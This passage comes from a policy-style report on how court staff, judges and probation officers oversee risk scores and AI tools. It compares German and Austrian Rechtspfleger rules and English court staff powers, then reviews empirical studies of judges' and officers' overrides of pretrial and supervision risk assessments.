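The 1998 bill proposed giving parties the same appeal against a Rechtspfleger's decision as against a judge's. Where the general rules allowed no appeal, parties could file an objection, which the Rechtspfleger would either grant or pass to a judge. The government considered this objection procedure constitutionally necessary, so even an independent, trained officer acting under a statute could not have the final word within the court. A Rechtspfleger would also have to hand a matter to the judge if, for example, it was too closely connected with the judge's own work to handle separately. If the judge sent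 it back with a view on the law, the Rechtspfleger would have to follow that view.

One dispute behind the bill was over the older procedure, which sent objections to a judge of the same court. The government wanted to abolish it because the judge had to learn the file from scratch, often in an unfamiliar area of law. A court that refers every doubtful AI output to a judge would have the same problem, and could lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

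The other dispute was about whether a Rechtspfleger should also prepare drafts for judges. The Deutscher Bundestag document records that the government wanted to repeal the provision allowing this, because the provision treated an independent officer as the judge's assistant. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, replied that the states could not do without it. A law clerk who oversees a drafting tool for the judge who employs her would have the same conflict between independence and assistance, because she would be expected to stop a draft even when the judge wants it urgently.

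An officer who decides cases need not be independent of the judge. In Austria, the Rechtspfleger must follow the responsible judge's instructions. JUSLINE's *§ 8 RpflG Weisungsrecht des Richters* requires general instructions on legal questions to be in writing, and the Rechtspfleger keeps them in a register. JUSLINE's *§ 9 RpflG Erledigung durch den Richter* allows a judge to take over a difficult or important matter but requires the judge to note this in the file. Parties can challenge the Rechtspfleger's decisions as they would a judge's, under JUSLINE's *§ 11 RpflG Anfechtbarkeit der Entscheidungen des Rechtspflegers*. The judge's independence covers the Rechtspfleger's work because the judge controls it, and the written instructions record how.

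### Which safeguards a staff overseer has

The powers of ordinary court staff can be very narrow. In England, before a 2018 reform, staff of the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, could not change a hearing's starting time even if both sides agreed, according to the UK Government's *Authorised Court and Tribunal Staff*. The reform bill let senior judges authorize staff to exercise judicial functions, with guaranteed independence and under judicial supervision. The government expected these staff to handle routine matters, such as issuing a witness summons or extending a deadline, and thought they were unlikely to decide contested matters.

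The bill let the committees that write court rules choose most of these functions and set the necessary qualifications. The law reform group JUSTICE, in *Courts and Tribunals Briefing HL Committee Stage* (2018), objected that the legislative process should settle both. The government could answer that judges and practitioners scrutinize the committees' choices and that Parliament scrutinizes the rules. The objection is stronger for an AI overseer whose powers come only from a court's internal policy, because those powers would receive neither form of scrutiny.

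The table compares a law clerk assigned to oversee a tool with the American and German officers.

| Safeguard | US magistrate judge | German Rechtspfleger | Law clerk overseeing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Section 636 lists the powers | A statute transfers specific work | The AI Act requires authority but grants no power to decide cases |
| Independence | Fixed term; removal only for cause | Guaranteed by statute | None; the clerk follows the judge's orders |
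| Reasons | Written findings for the parties when recommending a result | Depend on the procedure for the decision | None, unless the court requires them |
| Route to a judge | Objection or appeal | Appeal or objection | Immediate, if the clerk reports the problem |

The clerk lacks most of these safeguards, but she needs fewer of them as long as the judge makes every decision. Of the three, she can also reach a judge most easily, by walking down the corridor, but this doesn't help if she withholds an output and tells nobody.

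A technician in the court's administration may take orders from someone outside the case. The CCJE advises that when the judge in a case and the court administration give an assistant conflicting orders, the judge's decision should prevail. The same rule would suit a technician whose manager wants to keep a tool running during a hearing even though the judge has rejected it.

### What staff can do without deciding a case

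Court staff can check anything a tool produces. They can recompute a score, look up every citation in a draft, and report what they find to the judge. Unless the judge has ordered otherwise, a law clerk can also decline to use AI for her own research memo. None of this takes a decision away from the judge.

Staff can probably correct clerical errors too, if they keep the original and show the correction to the judge and the parties. Contini and colleagues describe a similar practice in many Italian courts, where judges dictate the minutes of a hearing to speech-recognition software. The lawyers and parties read the text on a second screen as it appears and can ask for changes. They can check it without understanding the software because they have just heard the judge dictate it. If both lawyers have the criminal record, they can confirm almost as easily that a risk report is missing a jail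 sentence.

For errors that are open to dispute, the best solution is a temporary hold. The overseer blocks the output, gives a written reason, and refers the matter to the judge, who decides whether to use it. This gives staff more authority than a note does, because the output stays blocked if a busy judge does nothing. To make the hold lawful, the judge could follow the Austrian model and issue a written standing instruction telling staff to hold any score whose listed factors do not match the record and to inform both lawyers. The hold should not delay the hearing, because the judge can proceed without the score and a delay could keep a defendant in jail for another night.

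Suspending a tool for the whole court does not decide anyone's case, so a technology office could do it in an emergency. But a suspension still affects how judges work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*, Contini (2020) points out that whoever can switch the functions of court software on and off becomes a co-owner of the judicial procedure, and argues that the more the software affects judges' work, the more involved they need to be. The court's judges should therefore approve the conditions for a suspension in advance. If a statute requires a risk score at every bail hearing, the office would also need legal authority to stop supplying one.

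Staff should not choose which defendants' scores the judge sees or replace a disputed score with their own. In the case of the locked treatment center, the clerk may hold the report and explain why the score is doubtful, but the judge has to hear both lawyers and decide whether the earlier sentence counts as incarceration.

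## Do judges correct the errors of risk scores?

When a clerk holds back a doubtful risk score, the judge must decide what to do with it. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also trusted the sentencing judge to give a score its proper weight. Both arrangements protect defendants only if judges can tell when a score is wrong. Studies of courts in Wisconsin, Kentucky, Virginia and a large mid-Atlantic city show that judges often decide against a tool's recommendation. There is much less evidence that they do so in the right cases, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not.

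### Why court records can't settle the question

Court records show how released defendants behaved, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 defendants. Judge A overrides it for 60 of them, and 12 of those 60 fail, meaning they miss a court date or commit a new crime. Whether she chose well depends on the 40 she detained. If 28 of them would have failed, she released the safer defendants, and her overrides corrected many of the tool's mistakes. If only 4 would have failed, she detained the safer defendants and released the riskier ones. The court's records would show 60 releases and 12 failures in both cases.

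A judge may have detained a defendant because of something the risk score leaves out, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom. Assuming that this defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same score then makes him look safer than he is.

Random assignment of cases to judges can get around the problem. Suppose Judge B, who is more lenient, receives another 100 defendants whom the tool would detain. He releases 90, and 30 of them fail. If he had released all 100, between 30 and 40 would have failed, depending on what the other ten did. Because the cases were assigned randomly, Judge A's 100 should include about as many who would fail. If she had picked the 60 she released at random, 18 to 24 of them would have failed. Only 12 did, so she sorted defendants better than chance. With so few cases, luck could explain part of the gap, and real studies need many more.

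The method depends on having some very lenient judges, because they leave few outcomes unknown. If no judge releases nearly everyone, researchers have to extend the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate the result for a judge who releases everyone.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, took a different approach and randomized the tool. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at first hearings, where a judicial officer chooses between two kinds of release. A signature bond requires only a signed promise to return, while cash bail requires the defendant to deposit money first. (The county calls these officers commissioners, but most of the research calls them judges.)

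*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which employees of the clerk's office calculated the PSA for every case. When the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age they were based on. The judge decided odd-numbered cases without the PSA. Another employee numbered the cases in the order they came in, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The researchers believe this was the first randomized trial of how a risk assessment tool affects real judicial decisions.

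*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first arrests from the trial, around 40 percent of its cases. Because the data were interim, the paper describes its results as an illustration of its method. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation.

| The tool recommended | Judge differed, PSA not shown | Judge differed, PSA shown |
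|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Judges rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations they saw, which suggests they were not deferring blindly. They accepted most recommendations of a signature bond, but they would have chosen one in most of those cases anyway.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but the counts give a rate of 75.5 percent. Judges who never saw the recommendation agreed with it about 70 percent of the time. Seeing the PSA therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen. A court that reports only how often its judges agree with a tool will greatly overstate the tool's influence.

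A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin shows how the PSA might tip a decision. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The district attorney's office wanted $300 in cash bail, and the public defender asked for a signature bond. The official hearing the case called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which supported a signature bond.

### Whether the PSA reduced errors

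Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Only false negatives can be identified from the records, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it.

Researchers can still measure the change in false positives because the split was random. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, and each of those people gets either a signature bond or cash bail. If the PSA lowers the share who get a signature bond and behave well, it must raise the share who get cash bail unnecessarily by the same amount.

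In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 51.6 percent of defendants in the group without the PSA received a signature bond and kept their court dates, compared with 51.1 percent in the group with it. False positives therefore rose by roughly half a point. False negatives rose slightly, from 23.1 to 23.3 percent. For new crimes, both kinds of error fell slightly, by less than two points in total.

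None of these changes is statistically significant, but the PSA may still have had an effect, because the raw counts leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on the combined error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin, and they consider their estimates relatively precise. To see whether judges who had the PSA were better at rejecting its bad advice, they also separated the cases in which it recommended cash bail from those in which it recommended a signature bond. The results were similar, and they conclude that judges do not necessarily override the tool correctly.

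Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the PSA's recommendations would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judges did, particularly for non-white defendants, without clearly reducing false negatives (missed risks). The comparison depends on how the two errors are weighed. For missed court dates, judges deciding without the PSA did better than the tool if a false positive counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For violent crime, they did better even if a false positive counts as only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favored the tool.

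Much of this result may come from the county's policy rather than from the scores. The local matrix recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while judges who did not see the PSA imposed it in 25 percent. Only about 6 percent of defendants went on to commit a violent crime, so a rule that recommends cash bail this often is bound to be unnecessarily harsh on many people. A county could make the recommendations more lenient without changing the scores.

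The trial's final report, summarized in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers more cases. The DMF, or Decision-Making Framework, is the county's matrix. Decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations when the commissioner had the PSA. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, for instance, 45 percent received a signature bond with the PSA, compared with 58 percent without it. But the PSA had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. New crimes occurred in 28 percent of the cases with the PSA and 27 percent of those without it.

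Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations but are certain of neither. The PSA may have ranked risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail itself may also have had little effect on behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a commissioner who corrected every wrong score could hardly have lowered the crime rate.

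*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December 2019 memo, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final summary of these results appeared.

### Which judges improve on the tool

The Dane County results are averages, which can hide good and bad overrides that cancel out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares individual judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain defendants. The data begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The sample included 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

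The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge who detains almost everyone will see few failures however poorly she predicts them. For a judge who releases 70 percent of defendants, they found the cutoff that would release the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. They then used the near-random assignment of cases and the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what share of the people below that cutoff would fail if judges released all of them. If the defendants the judge actually released failed at a higher rate than this estimate, her overrides made her decisions less accurate.

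When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and the remaining 10 percent did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 percent increase. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only violent crimes.

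The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. They also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to differ from the others in how they use information that the algorithm lacks.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions using only the recorded facts available to the original tool. The successful judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever else they noticed in the courtroom must have helped. The other judges' decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that the extra information only made their decisions less consistent.

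The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence. In a survey, the less successful judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

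Ten percent of 62 judges is only about six people, so this description of a successful judge is tentative. The standard of success is also open to dispute. A judge who releases a single mother despite a high score may know that she could well miss a court date but think that jail would do more harm. If she missed it, the study would count that against the judge. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and they find similar results across groups of defendants by race, age, education and severity of the charge. This answers the legal objection, but a judge may still have humane reasons for considering more than the risk of misconduct.

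Angelova and colleagues' results seem to contradict the Wisconsin trial, in which the judges did better than the tool. One reason is that the studies compared judges with tools in different ways. The trial evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood, including the county's strict matrix. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so it could not do worse merely by being too harsh. The tools and courts also differ, and Dane County's commissioners may have predicted better than the typical judge in the other city. Deferring to a tool more often could therefore reduce errors in one court and add unnecessary cash bail in another.

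Judges can't tell from their own cases which group they belong to, because of the selective labels problem. A court could give each judge this kind of comparison, with guidance on which facts predict failure. Angelova and colleagues also raise the possibility of constraining the least skilled decision-makers. That would be harder to arrange, because a judge who isn't allowed to override a score arguably no longer decides that part of the case.

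### What recommendations do to decisions in Kentucky

Evidence from Kentucky helps show whether a recommendation influences judges apart from the information in the score. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research, explains that Kentucky bail judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cutoff. Defendants just above and just below the cutoff pose almost the same risk, so if judges began to treat the two groups differently after the change, the recommendation is probably the cause.

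In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used decisions from 2011 to 2013 and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. She argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him.

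A recommendation doesn't fully protect a judge from blame. In the San Francisco case, the victim's sister held the judge responsible despite the PSA's recommendation. But Albright's explanation still matters for oversight, because a judge who avoids blame by following recommendations has little reason to look for mistakes in them, and she risks more blame if she overrides one and turns out to be wrong. She would be most reluctant to override the tool when it recommends release and she suspects, but can't prove, that the score is too high or too low.

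Albright's result is consistent with the small overall effect in Wisconsin because it applies to cases near a cutoff, where a judge could reasonably decide either way. It provides little evidence about defendants with very high or very low scores.

### Whose scores Virginia judges overrode

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its use in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the study found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge would depart from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but being Black was associated with longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the racial difference may be due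 to judges' bias against people outside their own group.

This pattern may mean that judges follow advice selectively, when it fits their beliefs, but the data can't establish what they were thinking. Even so, the result seriously weakens the idea that overrides protect defendants from a flawed tool. If judges depart from the tool's recommendations in ways that lengthen Black defendants' sentences, human review can introduce a disparity that the recommendations did not contain.

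Virginia judges probably made some departures for reasons other than correcting the score. A sentencing judge also considers punishment and deterrence, and may want to let a defendant keep a job even if the risk score is right. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, because the judge is pursuing a goal that the measured outcome leaves out. The problem is smaller in bail decisions, where the law often limits judges to considering the risk of flight and new crimes.

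Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert offenders. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people who were riskier in ways the score did not record, the simulation understates the increase in reoffending.

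The tool's influence on Virginia judges fell over time. If judges had become complacent and stopped thinking for themselves, its influence would probably have grown. But a court that adopts a tool for its accuracy gains little if judges gradually stop using it, and a trial lasting a year or two could miss the decline.

### Does frequent overriding rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk scores, which they consider reassuring for lawyers who worry about automation bias. The main studies partly support this conclusion, since judges in Wisconsin, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city often overrode recommendations. Experiments with volunteers also support it. In one experiment they describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

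The review acknowledges that good studies cover only a few tools in a small number of mostly American settings, and that more research over longer periods is needed. It selected studies through targeted rather than exhaustive searches. The wider literature is also weak. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, cited in the review, found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias.

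A high override rate is also weak evidence of how carefully judges examine the recommendations they accept. A judge who rejects half of them because she dislikes cash bail might accept the other half without reading the criminal record. She would appear independent in the statistics but miss any mistakes in the scores she accepted. Green observes that the policy documents that do cite research on people and algorithms usually focus on over-reliance. Angelova and colleagues' findings point to a different danger, that judges reject good advice for bad reasons.

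Judges' predictions without a tool suggest why this happens. In a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that the review summarizes, judges released defendants with a predicted 75 percent risk of failure at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. A judge with these habits would override a correct high score when the current charge looked minor.

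These studies measure whether decisions fit what defendants went on to do, or would have done. They don't test whether judges notice the kind of error in the San Francisco case, where someone misread the record and entered a wrong fact. The Dane County printout included the criminal history behind the scores, so a judge there could have found such a mistake, but nobody planted wrong entries to see how many judges would. Finding one requires comparing two documents, not predicting behavior, so a judge who is poor at forecasting might still do it well if she had the time. Probation and pretrial officers, who work with these records every day, may be more likely to catch them.

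### Why the results may not apply to language models

Most of the tools in these studies are simple statistical scores, so the results may not apply to software that writes summaries and draft orders.

A judge who receives a risk score still has other sources of information. In Dane County, these included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes the defense lawyer's description of the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. An AI-written summary may replace the documents the judge would otherwise have read, which leaves her with less to check it against. Rejecting an AI-drafted order also takes more work than ignoring a score and deciding the case from the file, because the judge or her law clerk has to write another order. Both differences could make over-reliance more likely with language models than with risk scores, though the risk-score studies can't show whether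 it is.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3, the facts that go into the PSA in the bail cases and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. But no judge saw its answers, so the test measures how well a 2024 model predicts and doesn't show whether a judge would have caught its mistakes.

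It is harder to measure how well judges correct errors in drafts. With risk scores, a defendant either appears in court or does not, so with enough cases a researcher can compare the judges' choices with the tool's. Drafts have no such outcome, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. An experimenter would probably have to insert known errors into drafts and count how many of them the judges find.

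## Do probation and pretrial officers correct risk scores?

Probation and pretrial officers might catch mistakes that judges miss, partly because they often meet the person they assess. In many places they are court staff, and American federal courts have been able to appoint probation officers since 1925 (Cohen and VanBenschoten, 2014, *Does the Risk of Recidivism for Supervised Offenders Improve Over Time?*). But the officer who could check a score is often the person who produced it. And in most of the research from the United States and Canada, officers' changes to risk levels made those levels worse at predicting reoffending.

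### The officer's two jobs

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) for people on probation or under supervision after prison. The officer rates the person on 15 items covering criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitude toward supervision. The ratings add up to a score from 0 to 18, which puts the person at one of four risk levels: low (0 to 5), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) or high (13 or more). The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person. Research on the PCRA is therefore evidence about officers' judgment, not about what judges do with a score.

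An officer who thinks the risk level is wrong can override it if a supervising officer approves. Policy overrides cover sex offenders, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An officer can make a discretionary override for any other reason but has to justify it in writing.

Correcting an entry replaces a wrong fact, and the score then changes under the tool's own rules, while overriding a level replaces the result and leaves the facts as entered. The miscounted jail days in San Francisco called for a correction rather than an override.

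The person who made such a mistake will have trouble finding it. Suppose an officer overlooks an earlier jail sentence and the score comes out too low. Her own impression of the man also leaves out the jail sentence, so the score doesn't surprise her and she probably won't reopen the file. Her supervisor won't notice either if he reviews only overrides, because she hasn't asked for one. A colleague who reads the record without having scored it has a better chance of finding the mistake.

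### What happened when federal officers changed the level

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covers 58,524 first PCRA assessments from August 2012 to December 2013. Officers overrode the risk level in 9.4 percent of them, and only about 2 percent of those overrides lowered it. About two-thirds of the overrides were policy overrides, mostly for sex offenders, whom federal policy recommended placing at the highest level until officers had assessed them thoroughly.

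If officers know something the score lacks, the low-risk people they move to the high level should reoffend more often than those they leave at the low level. The table shows the share of each group with a new arrest within 12 months.

| Original PCRA level | Level left unchanged | Raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% of 17,881 | 4.2% of 1,272 |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% of 21,593 | 10.8% of 1,157 |
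| Moderate | 21.0% of 10,197 | 21.0% of 907 |
| High | 32.0% of 3,350 | – |

At every original risk level, people whom officers raised to high were rearrested about as often as others at that level. The same was true of arrests for violent offenses.

Closer supervision may have prevented some crimes, but it is unlikely to have hidden good judgment by the officers. Each month, officers made 3.1 contacts with each low-risk person they had raised to high, or with people who knew that person, compared with 1.1 for other low-risk people. But people whom the PCRA itself rated high had 3.3 contacts a month, and 32 percent of them still had a new arrest. If the overrides were right, supervision must have cut the arrest rate of the low-risk people raised to high from somewhere near 32 percent to almost exactly the rate of low-risk people whom nobody had moved, and done the same at the other two levels.

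The few downward overrides look better. Officers lowered 62 people from low/moderate to low risk, and four of them had a new arrest. At the usual rate for their original level, about seven would have, but with so few people, chance could easily account for the difference.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, extended the analysis to 259,571 people and followed them for two years. Officers overrode 10.6 percent of the assessments. Among the people affected, the AUC fell from 0.67 for the original levels to 0.56 for the adjusted ones, little better than chance. The drop was steepest for sex offender policy overrides, from 0.66 to 0.51. This was almost inevitable because officers placed 93 percent of this group at the same level, leaving almost nothing to rank them by. Discretionary overrides, a fairer test of officers' own judgment, lowered the AUC only from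 0.67 to 0.63. These figures cover only the roughly one in ten people whose level changed, so the loss of accuracy across the whole system was smaller.

The officers' written reasons help explain why discretionary overrides did not improve prediction. More than half of the reasons involved factors the PCRA already measures, such as substance abuse or criminal history. An officer who raises someone's level because of drug use counts the drug use twice. Other reasons concerned workload, such as the time it takes to monitor a person's location electronically. The extra work may justify giving the officer more hours for the case, but the override also labels the person as riskier.

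### Overrides in Canada and elsewhere

Canadian research mostly concerns the Level of Service instruments, a family of risk tools that includes the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes with 24,245 people convicted of other crimes. According to the summary by Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, officers overrode the risk levels of 35.1 percent of the people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1 percent of the others, and predictions were less accurate after the overrides on every measure of reoffending.

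Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, analyzed the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode 15.4 percent of the risk levels and raised them in 94.1 percent of those cases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

One explanation for so many upward overrides is that officers, like judges, may fear blame if someone they treated leniently commits a crime. But caution can't be the only reason overrides make predictions worse. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Guay and Parent of 3,646 people in Canada, in which officers lowered 144 risk levels and raised only 93, yet the adjusted levels still predicted worse than the original ones.

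Overrides do not always reduce predictive accuracy by much. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, studied young people in Ohio, where officers overrode 7 percent of assessments. Both the original and the adjusted risk levels predicted reoffending. The original levels predicted it better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

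Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools. Lowenkamp helped construct the PCRA, and Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, as Orton and colleagues disclose. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) best addresses that concern because it covers a wider literature of 21 studies and eight tools. In the studies that analyzed overridden cases separately, the average AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. The review probably includes several of the studies above, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it shows that the result extends beyond one tool or country.

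### Do two officers give the same person the same score?

Officers also use judgment when they rate the items, before any override. Kennealy (2018), in *Are Pretrial Services Officers Reliable in Rating Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools?*, tested how consistent these ratings were in one American county agency that used a seven-item pretrial tool from Ohio. Two supervisors rescored 103 randomly chosen cases that 21 officers had already scored. On each item, the supervisor and the officer agreed more than 90 percent of the time. They reached the same total in 74.5 percent of cases and the same risk class (low, medium or high) in 83.3 percent, so the supervisors put about one defendant in six in a different class.

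Small disagreements on individual items add up across a tool. If disagreements on the seven items were independent, both people would agree on all seven in about 73 percent of cases, close to the 74.5 percent that Kennealy found for the total. On a 15-item tool such as the PCRA, with 96 percent agreement per item, they would agree on every item only about 54 percent of the time.

Kennealy considers the officers reliable, and they were by the usual statistical standards. But the supervisors worked partly from the officers' interview notes. If an officer forgot to ask about drug use or wrote down the wrong answer, the supervisor would probably have repeated the mistake. The supervisors gave slightly higher scores on average (2.78 against 2.54), which might mean officers missed risk factors more often than they added false ones.

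Fewer than 4 percent of studies of risk assessment tools had checked agreement, according to a review cited in a brief from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance. More recently, Caleb Lloyd, Ariel Stone and Darcy Coulter compared how well a tool called DRAOR predicted reoffending in different officers' caseloads. According to the summary in Federal Probation (2024), they found no evidence of a difference, but they had no data on what officers did to reduce each person's risk.

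Officers can agree on a score that is inaccurate. In *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*, Hamilton, Ursino and Kim analyzed 131,899 assessments made between 2012 and 2022. They found excellent agreement between raters, but the tool predicted reoffending only weakly to moderately and consistently overestimated risk. A second officer would therefore usually have confirmed a score that was too high. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the conclusion that the LS/CMI was not a viable long-term tool for the state.

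Training seems to help officers score consistently, although the evidence on which methods work is limited. In *Field reliability of the SAVRY with juvenile probation officers* (2012), 408 juvenile probation officers and social workers scored four standard case descriptions with a tool for assessing young people's risk of violence. They agreed closely with the experts' ratings, and those trained by an experienced peer did better than those trained by an expert. But written cases are easier than real ones because everyone receives the same facts.

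In an early draft of a statewide policy, the Minnesota Department of Corrections would require certified training, annual refresher sessions and annual peer reviews. These measures are sensible, but a peer review that only rereads the first officer's notes would have the same weakness as Kennealy's study. Kennealy suggests two better checks. Officers could score the same video-recorded interview, or a second officer could sit in on an interview and score it separately. The second method tests real cases, but officers may interview more carefully when a colleague is watching.

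Minnesota's prison system has gone further and replaced the human scorer with its own risk tool, which is fully automated by design, according to Zach Hamilton Consulting's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025). Automation prevents two officers from reading the same record differently, but it does not correct wrong entries in the database, and it removes the person who might have noticed them.

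### Why an override rate says little about oversight

Staff very rarely override RisCanvi, a risk tool used in all prisons in Catalonia. They work in prisons rather than courts, and use the tool for decisions such as parole, short-term leave and transfers between prisons. RisCanvi had directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to an Eticas Foundation audit reported by Euronews (2024).

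AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes how psychologists, social workers and other professionals interview inmates every six months and enter their findings into the software, which returns a low, medium or high risk. About 100 of the 750 daily users act as validators, who decide whether the risk level fits the data their colleagues entered. This avoids part of the federal officers' problem, because someone other than the scorer reviews the result. An official told AlgorithmWatch that validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95 percent of cases.

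That figure could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that the validators rarely look closely. The tool's record makes the first explanation doubtful. According to a 2014 official report, RisCanvi had rated 77 percent of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 percent of those who did not as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 percent of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures are consistent if about 11 percent of inmates reoffended. Out of 1,000 inmates, the tool would rate about 470 as medium or high risk, and about 380 of them would not reoffend. If validators changed 5 percent of all results, or 50, they could correct at most about one in eight of those 380 ratings.

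This doesn't prove that the validators were careless. A person with a medium risk of reoffending may well stay out of trouble, so the rating was not necessarily a mistake. The 95 percent is one official's estimate, and the tool has changed since 2014. The Catalan Justice Department told the newspaper Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found the tool's predictive ability robust and comparable to that of similar tools abroad. But even if the tool predicted perfectly, we would not know from that whether validators could catch a wrong entry.

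A high override rate doesn't show that officers are correcting errors either. Suppose three probation offices each produce 1,000 scores, 50 of them wrong. The first overrides 20 scores, all of them wrong. The second overrides 150, of which only 10 were wrong, so it leaves 40 errors in place and spoils 140 good scores. The third overrides 20 at random, which would fix about one error on average. The first and third offices report the same 2 percent override rate, although only the first makes its scores more accurate.

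Override rules nevertheless tend to rely on the override rate. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy (Draft)* calls for further investigation if an agency overrides more than 10 percent of cases. This threshold would flag the second office but not the third. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues report that tool developers have suggested a ceiling of 10 percent, or even 2 to 3 percent, but that nobody has calculated an ideal rate.

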